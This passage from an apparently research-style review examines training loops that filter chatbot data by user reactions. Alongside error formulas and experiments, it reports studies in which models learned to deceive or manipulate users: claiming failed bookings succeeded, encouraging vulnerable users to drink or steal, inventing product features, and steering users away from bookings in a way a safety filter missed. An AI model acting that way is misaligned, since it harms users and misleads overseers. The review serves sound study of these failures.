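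- **Plant faults in good answers.** Remove a requirement, change a fact or break the code, and see whether the rating falls. To test for favouritism, show the filter the same answer under different model names, and compare its ratings with people's for answers from its own model family and from others.
- **Compare its reactions with those of real users it wasn't trained on.** The test conversations should have the normal mix of reactions. Criticism, praise and leaving without comment need separate scores, because a single average can hide a filter that almost never criticises or constantly says thank you.
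- **Have people rate new answers from the model under study.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases, then checking whether the main conclusions hold. For a filter, the main question is whether people would accept the same answers.
- **Try a different simulator.** If two simulators disagree about which answers to accept, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement proves less, because models can share the same error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out.
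- **Repeat the human ratings on later generations.** Suh, Raj and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on old logs can become unrealistic as the assistant changes. A filter that works on generation 0 may misjudge the kinds of answers that generation 5 has learned to write.

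## What happens over many rounds when the filter makes mistakes?

How many failed answers enter the training data depends on the model as well as the filter. Suppose the model succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the filter accepts a share a of the successes and a share f of the failures. Then:

share of failures in the training data = f × (1 − s) ÷ [a × s + f × (1 − s)]

As an illustration, take a filter that accepts 44% of successes and 3% of failures:

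| Model's success rate | Accepted successes per 1,000 attempts | Accepted failures per 1,000 attempts | Failures in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 28.5 | 56% |
| 10% | 44 | 27 | 38% |
| 30% | 132 | 21 | 14% |
| 60% | 264 | 12 | 4% |

These rates are hypothetical, but they resemble those of a classifier Kongsilp built for users' reactions. On held-out examples, it correctly identified 44% of approving reactions and misclassified about 3% of the others as approving. Its error rate in judging the answers themselves would be higher wherever users misjudged those answers.

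Even a weak model in the table could improve over several rounds, because filtering reduces failures from 90% in the model's own output to 38% in the training data. If the next generation reproduced that data exactly, it would succeed 62% of the time, and the following round's training data would contain only 4% failures. Whether a loop recovers from its filter's mistakes depends largely on what kind of mistakes they are.

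### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to a model trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The direction of learning depends on one number, J = a − f, known as Youden's index. If p is the share of failed answers, it changes at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the filter's verdicts. Everything except J is positive, so failures die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. Random errors that leave J positive only slow the learning. Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming tasks by training a three-billion-parameter model on verdicts with added errors. The model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The filter in the table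 has a J of 0.41, so failures should die out.

Other experiments also suggest that models tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on unit tests (small programs that check code) was 0.892 when the filter misjudged 5% of successes and 5% of failures, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of each. When the filter misjudged 50% of each, making it no better than a coin toss, the best score was still 0.781. The comparison used one random seed and recorded each run's peak, which can hide a later decline.

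Real filters don't make mistakes at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural errors of weak test suites in three families of models. The share of wrongly accepted programs fell in one family and stayed about the same in the other two, so the errors didn't build up. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks, which an average error rate would not have revealed.

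Uneven errors can reverse the outcome of a loop even if the average looks good. Suppose a shopping assistant succeeds in 10% of its attempts. In another 5% it gives up so graciously that the user thanks it, and the remaining 85% are obvious failures. The filter accepts 44% of the successes, 60% of the gracious failures and none of the obvious ones. It therefore accepts only about 3% of all failures, as before. If each generation reproduces its training data exactly, this happens:

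| Generation | Successes | Gracious failures | Obvious failures | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 7% |
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 55% |
| 10 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 59% |

The first round removes the obvious failures, so the model improves greatly. After that, only successes and gracious failures remain, and the filter accepts gracious failures more often than successes. J therefore falls from 0.41 for generation 0 to −0.16 from generation 1 onwards. An experimenter who checked the filter only once, before the first round, would expect steady improvement, and the rising acceptance rate would seem to confirm it.

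### A year of nightly training

Kongsilp ran 127 self-training loops on small Qwen3 models, some for a simulated year. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A filter then chose which attempts to learn from, and overnight training updated an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the frozen model. Training continued from the previous night's adapter and replayed recent examples, so a bad example could have a lasting effect.

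Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product and buys it. The shop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counted 0.5 or more as a success. The model also took a regular exam on 50 requests that it never practised, scored from 0 to 100. With 0.6 billion parameters, it started at about 13. These are the average exam scores under different filters:

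| What decided which attempts to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | – | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, after hearing the user | 45 | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

In separate year-long runs, five models that judged their own work after hearing the user learned quickly and then lost most of what they had gained. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A single run filtered by the true outcome was at 61 on day 365. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and the models declined with all of them.

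This looks like the rise and fall in the shopping example, but Kongsilp's data doesn't establish the cause. Between 17% and 47% of the attempts that self-judging models learned from were failures, yet among these models the share of failures only weakly predicted which ones did badly. Some of the gap could also come from a difference in training. With every filter except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt, and successful retries were used for preference training.

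### Polite users and a reader of reactions

As an alternative to self-judging, Kongsilp used a separate small model that was given the user's request and reaction but never the assistant's work. It stayed frozen, so the assistant's training couldn't change it. The first version was trained on about 45,500 reactions, most from the graded labels that Peng and colleagues extracted from WildChat. It worked moderately well with a simulated user who either said nothing or gave a plain verdict. The assistants averaged 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for self-judging, although one of the five ended at 6.

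The second version learned from labels written by a larger model, many of them for WildChat conversations. Kongsilp tested it with a more realistic simulated user, who often gave up when the assistant bought nothing. Two of the five assistants reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of these three had learned from between one and three attempts in which it bought nothing and the user politely gave up. In one attempt, the user asked for men's loafers, received nothing, and warmly thanked the assistant for trying. The reader gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence.

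One bad example could do so much damage because WebShop runs mostly teach a single habit, which is whether to buy anything at all. The untrained model bought something in only 19% of its exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true successes, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. An accepted give-up teaches the model not to buy, and the first night's training used at most six examples. The collapsed models bought something in 4% of tasks. With almost no successes left to accept, 96% to 100% of the examples they learned from were falsely accepted failures, as the formula predicts when s is close to zero. Chat skills probably depend less on any one habit, so the same error rate might damage a chatbot more slowly.

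The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and assigned a score only if it was. Among recorded reactions in which users gave up or complained politely, it labelled 1.0% as approval, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of five assistants scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning, on the first night, from a single case of a user giving up. The test somewhat favoured the third version, because Kongsilp had built that version after seeing the earlier failure and its labelling instructions included an almost identical example.

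The four successful assistants then slowly declined, to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Failures made up only 2% to 10% of what they had learned from, but the strict reader accepted only about two attempts a day, while the true-outcome filter accepted about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined, and suggests testing a true-outcome filter that is limited to two attempts a day. The assistants may have overfitted, because the nightly training replayed the last 40 or 50 accepted attempts. At two a day, the model practised each one for about three weeks.

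A loop on chat logs could have the same shortage if it accepted only clear praise. In WildChat, users praise about 1% or 2% of the replies they respond to. A simulated user that praised at the same rate would approve only 100 to 200 of 10,000 answers. Loosening the filter supplies more examples but lets in more failures, and Kongsilp's results suggest that either a strict or a loose filter can ruin a long run.

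### When the user can't see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. To remove this advantage, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, in which the customer can't see the company's database. τ²-bench is the successor to the customer service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used to compare real and simulated customers, which had the same restriction.

Before any training, the third version of the reader classified 292 conversations and found approval in 34 of them, 20 of which were failures. The results differed by subject:

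| Subject | Approval after a completed task | Approval after a failed task | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | −0.24 |

These rates are rough because they rest on only 34 approvals, but the same reader seems to have been a useful filter for retail and a misleading one for airlines. It read the customers correctly, but they were wrong about what the agent had done, and reading their messages better would not fix that. The person writing the landlord email is in a similar position when thanking the chatbot.

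Kongsilp then ran the loop for 30 days. For both sizes of model, 80% of the accepted conversations were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's completion rate fell from 23% to 4% on its exam tasks and from 25% to 2% on the airline tasks. The smaller model's performance didn't change in the two subjects it practised, perhaps because it learned from only about two conversations a day.

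Training on true successes also lowered the larger model's overall exam score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its successes were in airline tasks, where its score rose from 28% to 35%. Its score fell from 11% to 6% in retail, and from 32% to 10% in telecom, which it never practised. Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiment couldn't have shown one subject improving while others got worse, because it used separate models for each kind of puzzle. A loop on WildChat could show this, because a filter that keeps only good answers will keep more of them for subjects the model already handles well. Experimenters can limit the problem by accepting a fixed number of answers per subject.

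These results are less certain than the WebShop ones. Each condition had three runs, the exams were small, and no model went through the 30 days without training. The final difference between the two filters for the larger model, 13% against 4%, wasn't statistically significant.

### Do bad lessons cause bad outcomes?

Kongsilp pooled 97 WebShop runs and compared the share of failures in each model's first two weeks of training data with its exam score on day 14. Models with more failures in their training data usually scored lower (rank correlation −0.81).

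The correlation is partly circular. A collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures, so any attempt its filter accepts is probably a failure. The share of failures among accepted attempts is then a result of the collapse as well as a possible cause. The runs filtered by the true outcome also strengthen the correlation, because they had no failures in their data and all ended above 60. Across the other 72 runs, the correlation was −0.61.

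The first night provides better evidence because all the models were about equally capable when it began. Among the 20 runs that used a reader of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed like this. The runs used different versions of the reader and different simulated users, so this isn't a controlled experiment either. A cleaner test would start with identical models and deliberately add a failed attempt to the first night's data for half of them.

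Kongsilp's findings may not carry over to larger models, which might judge their own work better. Kongsilp simulated all the users, ran most conditions only three to five times, and tested each question on a single benchmark. Kongsilp could calculate the share of failures in the training data because the chosen tasks had known outcomes. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have no outcome labels, so an experimenter who uses them can see how many answers the filter accepts but not how many of those are failures. The experimenter could estimate that number by mixing in prompts with an answer key, although the filter may make different mistakes on ordinary requests.

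### Models that exploit simulated users

Kongsilp's users gave misleading reactions whatever the model did, but a model can also learn behaviour that causes such reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with a loop that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, using the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

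They tested four situations in which users might reward bad behaviour:

- In a therapy chat, the user wants encouragement to drink, gamble or steal. The model learned to give it.
- In a booking chat, the booking tool fails but the user can't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In an advice chat, the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
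- In a political chat, the user's question reveals an opinion. The model learned to agree with it, however extreme it was.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had been trained to be safe and rarely behaved this way. Most of the experiments used KTO, but preliminary ones used a self-training loop that fine-tuned the model on the best conversations. The results were similar, though the behaviour emerged more slowly and less reliably. Similar results are expected because training on accepted answers is equivalent to reinforcement learning.

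In a more realistic version of the therapy chat, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short description of each user, and the vulnerable ones were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them the harmful encouragement while still giving the others sensible advice. In another version, half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was their favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue.

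The filter's average accuracy again hides the problem. The filter rewards good advice with 98% of users, so J is positive overall, but J is negative for the other 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can learn a different behaviour for each. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity would miss this. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on those tests as the original model.

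Adding a safety filter helped only partly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking chat, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the failed booking. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

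The experiment shows that a loop can find and exploit a weakness in its users, but it doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are among real users. Williams and colleagues built the weaknesses into the simulation by making the booking tool always fail and by giving users in the advice chat a good experience after they made the harmful choice. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for the loop to learn to exploit them.

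### What later studies found

Later work confirmed the basic effect in less extreme situations. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot helped simulated shoppers choose between three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers trained it on ratings the shoppers gave immediately after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily, but the real value of the purchases fell until shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

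Liang and colleagues found a remedy that Williams and colleagues hadn't tried. They simulated what happened after the purchase and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. They argue that the simulated outcome doesn't need to be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. This works for a television, because its resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. It is harder for the landlord email, because a model that simulates the landlord's response has to read the email, and the chatbot could learn to write emails that appeal to the simulated landlord.

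In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a process very close to one round of a self-training loop. Two models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each item, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version most of them preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, though the absolute rates were often small. For Qwen3-8B, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, and the share of social media posts with false information rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of social media posts with false information fell from 7.8% to 6.6%. A single round doesn't show whether such changes would build up over many rounds.

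El and Zou also tested on people a related method that taught the model to predict the simulated people's thoughts as well. Human participants preferred the resulting sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so some of what a model learns from simulated users works on real ones. This doesn't mean that the false claims persuaded people, since most of the pitches contained none.

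Studies of real users support the assumption that people sometimes reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% showed severe possible distortion of beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. Both figures are well below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested, although they saw little sign that the effect weakened with even smaller groups.

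Ordinary flattery may be a more common problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred an AI that affirmed their views because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

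*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that the pressure towards flattery may be limited. Participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average, and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic assistants and an ordinary one. A filter based on approval might therefore stop a model from becoming more objective without pushing it much further towards flattery. The effect could be different with simulated users, because they tend to rate conversations more generously than people do.

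None of these studies retrained a model repeatedly on feedback from real users. They make it more plausible that a deployment loop would reward some manipulation, but they don't show how quickly the manipulation would develop or whether a company's other safety training would prevent it.

### When models train on each other's answers

In all of these experiments, each model learns from its own output. In practice, people publish answers from many chatbots, and developers may train on any of them. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) developed a theory of two models that train partly on each other's output. Curation here means users choose which outputs to keep, as an acceptance filter does. Ferbach and colleagues had shown that in an idealised loop with one model, curation makes the output more like what users prefer, but in the two-model theory it can make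 the output less like what users prefer.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Chatbot A's users choose answers that are slightly clearer and much shorter. On their own, these choices would raise A's clarity by 1 point and lower its detail by 2 points. Chatbot B trains on A's answers and also becomes less detailed. A then trains on B's answers, which now lack the detail needed to explain things properly, and loses 0.8 points of clarity for each point of detail it had already lost. A's clarity therefore changes by 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 points overall, even though its users consistently chose clearer answers.

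In the theory, whether this happens depends on how closely the direction in which curation pushes the model matches the direction that would improve it most for its users, and on how much the exchange between the models distorts that push. Curation is certain to help if the match is close enough to outweigh the distortion. If the two models exchange nothing, the other model adds no distortion.

The theory also requires the two models to settle into a stable state, which they do if each round of training includes enough real data. Zhang and colleagues' own example, with one model that writes captions and another that makes images, doesn't settle. It has a stable state, but repeated retraining would never reach it, because one part of any deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.6 per cycle. The chatbot example does settle, so the reversal doesn't depend on this flaw.

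The best experimental evidence comes from image models. Zhang and colleagues trained two of them on a mixture of real photographs and selected outputs, with simulated users who preferred warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. They then increased the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its output warmer when the other model supplied at most 30% of the generated images in that data, but less warm in a setting where the other model supplied more. This result is less surprising than the theory suggests, because some of the extra images came from a model whose users preferred cool colours.

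In their language experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two copies of a very small Qwen model, one for summarising long articles and the other for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on data from the other. Each copy improved on the other's kind of text and hardly changed on its own. The experiment didn't show curation backfiring, but it did show that a preference learned on one kind of request may not carry over to another, which matters for WildChat because its requests are varied.

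An experimenter could test the theory on chat logs by running two loops on the same prompts, one with a simulated user who prefers short answers and one with a simulated user who prefers detailed answers. Each model would take a fixed share of its training data from the other's accepted answers. Repeating the experiment with shares of 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% would show whether stricter selection for one model ever makes its answers worse for its own user.

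## What is lost when no user ever meets the retrained model?

In the chat-log experiments, people sometimes judged the retrained model at the end, but their requests never trained another generation. In a deployment loop, people who use generation 1 may ask it for different things, give up on it, or get used to answers they would once have rejected, and all of this changes the data that trains generation 2. A fixed log misses these changes because it records only how people responded to the original chatbot.

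### A loop whose users can leave

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for a letter to their landlord in every round. Half of them accept only short letters and the other half accept only detailed ones. Generation 0 writes short letters 60% of the time, whoever is asking. Each new generation trains only on the accepted letters and reproduces their mix exactly.

In round 1, 300 of the people who like short letters get a short one, and 200 of the people who like detailed letters get a detailed one. Short letters make up 60% of the accepted ones, so generation 1 behaves just like generation 0. A loop with frozen prompts then reuses the same 1,000 requests, whereas in a loop with responsive users, the 500 disappointed people have left.

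| | Frozen prompts | Responsive users |
|---|---|---|
| People in round 2 who like short letters | 500 | 300 |
| People in round 2 who like detailed letters | 500 | 200 |
| Short letters accepted in round 2 | 300 | 180 |
| Detailed letters accepted in round 2 | 200 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate in round 2 | 50% | 52% |
| Short letters written by generation 2 | 60% | 69% |

The frozen loop never changes, however long it runs. With responsive users, another round raises the share of short letters to 84% and the acceptance rate to 57%. The company would see approval grow because the people who would have objected have left.

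Real users seldom leave after one bad letter, so real drift would be slower. They can also adapt their prompts. If people who like detail learn to write "include every date I called him", and the model does so, they stay and their letters remain in the training data. Responsive users can therefore speed up a drift or stop it, so an experimenter can't correct a frozen loop by assuming that its error always goes one way. Simulated users could be programmed to leave, but the experimenter would first need to know how often real users do.

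### What can WildChat's model updates show?

WildChat's chatbots switched to newer snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while the Allen Institute for AI was collecting conversations. A researcher can compare what people wrote before and after a switch, which is the closest these logs come to showing how users respond to a new version.

The comparison can show that behaviour changed at about that time, but the new model is only one possible cause. Different people may have been visiting the site, and the subjects people ask about shift with the news and the school year. The GPT-4 service was also down from July to November 2023, so four months separated the users before and after the first GPT-4 switch. Even if a researcher could rule out these other causes, the comparison would show only half of the loop, that a new model changed what users did. There is no evidence for the other half, that OpenAI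 trained the later snapshots on WildChat's conversations.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used these switches in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to look for a full loop between chatbots and their users. They hypothesize that a chatbot learns people's opinions and repeats them, and that people mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Opinions would then become less varied, and a false belief could become permanent.

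They first showed how this could happen in a mathematical model. A group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also hears the chatbot's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. The outcome depends on one quantity:

strength of the echo = number of people × weight the chatbot gives each person × weight each person gives the chatbot

The strength of the feedback is the factor by which a belief's weight changes when it passes from the chatbot to the users and back. If it is below 1, the feedback fades and the group finds the right answer. If it is above 1, the feedback grows until it outweighs new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the strength is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. But nobody knows the real weights, and Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion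 less weight as the group gets larger. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge other than users also weaken the feedback.

To test the hypothesis on WildChat, Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends and broad groups near the root. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured the diversity of users' messages by repeatedly picking two concepts and finding the smallest branch that contains both:

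diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) ÷ log(tree size)

If only the whole tree contains both concepts, the ratio and the diversity are both 1. In a tree of a million concepts where each pair's smallest shared branch has 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and the diversity is 0.5.

They then tested whether the trend in diversity turned sharply downward on the day of a switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp turn on that day would suggest that the new model caused it. On the main measure, they found a significant downward turn at all three switches they could test. But for the last switch, to the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5, four of six versions of the analysis found no significant turn, and one of those four estimated an upward turn. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

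A second analysis followed the heaviest 1% of users and controlled for factors including the individual user, the date, the language and the GPT-4 outage. Diversity fell with each additional update in all six versions, but the drop was statistically significant in only two, and it was not significant for the main measure (p = 0.07).

The sharp turns are reasonable evidence that users' messages changed when the model did, but weak evidence of a loop, because model snapshots differ in many ways. If a new one refused more political questions, people might ask fewer of them, even if the company had never trained on users' conversations. Qiu and colleagues say that they don't know why the drops happen and call the evidence preliminary. They also concede that OpenAI may not have used WildChat's conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general.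 That resemblance is doubtful, given how much WildChat's mix of requests differs from Bing Copilot's. Repeating the test on dates when the model didn't change would help show how often sharp turns appear by chance.

### Do people change how they use a chatbot?

If people hardly change their behaviour, frozen prompts lose less. Two studies from 2026 followed individual users over time, and both found that their habits changed very little.

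In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno studied the opening requests of 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They separated the task in each request from its phrasing, which included wording such as "please" and "can you help me". Users kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate but soon stopped finding new ways to ask. According to curves fitted to the data, an average regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of phrasing after 20 conversations.

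Early phrasing also predicted later phrasing. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For a training loop, this persistence matters more than its cause. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of it to the early conversations themselves. Their statistical model allows for differences between users, but it can't fully separate the effect of an early "please" from some people's general politeness.

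The study also found that people whose first few requests varied more in phrasing kept using the chatbot for longer. A company that trains on its users' conversations would therefore get more and more of its data from people who varied their early requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024 and compared the beginning and end of each person's history. Individuals' sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of their tasks that Copilot completed rose by at most 2%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as these individual changes. For example, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all Copilot conversations, mostly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the individual changes, and people who would become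 heavy users already differed from other users at the start.

In both studies, individuals mostly kept the habits they formed early. Both also found that WildChat users made new kinds of requests over time, although Hicke and Tomlinson found this only among light and moderate users. The number of different subjects and purposes in Copilot users' conversations instead fell by roughly 10% to 30%. WildChat identifies people only by hashed IP address, which makes its individual histories less reliable than Copilot's.

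This is fairly good news for experiments with frozen prompts, because a returning user's old requests may predict the next ones reasonably well. Most of what these experiments miss may be users arriving and leaving. An experimenter can imitate arrivals to some extent by drawing each round's prompts from users who first appeared a month after the previous round's users, but those people came to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, not the experimenter's model.

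A new model may also change users' habits. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed from their last requests to GPT-3.5 much more than those last requests differed from one another. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since requests on either side of the change were probably further apart in time, and people may have saved different tasks for the stronger model. Zhu and colleagues also date GPT-4's arrival to October 2023, but Qiu and colleagues' data includes a GPT-4 snapshot from before the July outage, so some of these people may have had earlier access. A control group who kept using GPT-3.5 over the same period would make the result more convincing.

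Familiarity can also make people dislike a new version. Zhu and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's abrupt replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users complained that their usual prompts no longer worked as well, and others felt they had lost a companion. Both reactions depended on months of experience with the old model, which a simulated user in an ordinary loop doesn't have.

### Experiments that gave people the retrained model

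A few research groups have repeatedly retrained a model on its conversations with people, giving people the new version each time. Most of them used games, which attract players cheaply and make success easy to measure.

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, built a free fantasy game in which over 13,000 people played characters and talked to a chatbot playing another character. The chatbot chose its replies from a vetted list. The researchers trained it on what the players said in character, whereas a self-training loop would use the chatbot's own replies. In a side test, a model trained on the players' lines picked the right reply from 20 options in 86.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for one trained on the chatbot's lines.

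The researchers trained three generations of models. On conversations from the game, the share of correct picks rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. They also compared models live by assigning one at random for each short game and recording how often players went on to another game. Training on the game's conversations raised that rate by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.7.

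The live test also revealed a problem that the offline tests had missed. A model with 622 million parameters made fewer mistakes than one with 90 million, but players were 3.2 points less likely to continue after talking to it. In a follow-up study, paid testers marked the larger model's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. A loop run on a fixed log would probably have kept the larger model.

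Small differences in how often players continue after a game affect how much data is available to train the next generation. The rates for individual models ranged from 68.2% to 75.2%. If the chance of continuing were the same after every game, the lowest rate would give an average of 3.1 games per player and the highest 4.0. The more entertaining model would yield about 28% more training data from the same number of players, whereas a loop with frozen prompts yields the same amount for every model.

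### How much of the improvement comes from the users?

When people use successive versions of a model, a rising success rate may mean that the people have improved. Two later experiments measured this by bringing back the original model at the end.

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) used a game in which a person wrote instructions for a software agent and the two collected sets of cards. The person could press a button at any moment to approve or disapprove of what the agent was doing. The researchers retrained the agent after each of 11 rounds, which together produced 46,573 instructions.

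*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a chatbot loop because it used no buttons. A person described several abstract shapes from a set of ten, and a model with eight billion parameters had to select them. When it chose wrongly, people wrote things like "try again" or described the shape in another way. A copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned read these follow-up messages and classified each selection as good or bad. In the best version of the method, the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on only the good selections, starting again each round with all the data collected so far. This is a self-training loop that filters its data by real people's reactions.

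| Experiment | Rounds | Success rate, first round | Success rate, last round | Original model with the later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi, instructions carried out | 11 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 70.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, games completed | 6 | 31% | 82% | 33% |

For the final comparison, Suhr and Artzi randomly assigned people to the original or the final agent. The final agent carried out 83.6% of instructions correctly, 16.9 points above the original's first-round score. The original agent had gained 3.7 points without retraining, so about a fifth of the apparent improvement came from the people, compared with almost none in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

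The people still changed how they wrote. In the card game, the share of instructions that asked for several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, perhaps because long instructions failed more often. People also left more of the walking to the agent. In the shape game, messages became shorter and used fewer different words over the first three rounds, and requests to start again became rarer as the model improved. Each new model therefore learned from somewhat different language than the last, and a fixed log wouldn't reproduce that change.

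Bringing back the original model shows how much the users improved, but not how much their changes helped or harmed the training. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second model trained only on first-round instructions throughout. The participants were also paid workers with a fixed goal. They couldn't take their requests elsewhere, as chatbot users can, and they had little reason to accept a wrong answer because the game showed them the right one.

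Chen and colleagues also found that progress can pause for reasons unrelated to users. Their best model stalled in rounds 4 and 5 and then improved again. When they branched off from round 3 with more trainable parameters, the stall disappeared. An experimenter who stopped after five rounds might have wrongly concluded that the loop had reached its limit.

### BlenderBot's public users

Meta tried something similar with open conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a public chatbot that the company intended to retrain in large batches on its users' conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first retraining. Adults in the United States had held more than 353,000 conversations with the chatbot and given over 155,000 pieces of feedback, mostly thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The retrained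 model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

About 30% of participants tested the chatbot's limits or sent it abuse, and even the well-meant feedback was unreliable. Paid raters thought 53% of the replies users had marked as nonsensical were good. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings agreed with the raters' clear verdicts 80.7% of the time, while one trained on the raters' labels agreed 88.8% of the time. Much of BlenderBot 3x's improvement may therefore come from the raters, whose labels were also used to train it.

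Before training the full model, Xu and colleagues ran a small version of a frozen loop. They retrained a three-billion-parameter model, had it write new replies to the old conversations, labelled these with the reward model and trained again. The second round raised the share of replies that the reward model labelled good from 90.4% to 94.5%, but the score for overlap with expert-written replies rose only from 17.5 to 17.8. Because the reward model also supplied the training labels for both rounds, the first measure probably exaggerates the second round's benefit. Giving the first-round model to the public would have provided an independent check, but the conversations Meta released come from BlenderBot 3, before any of this retraining.

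### What have companies reported?

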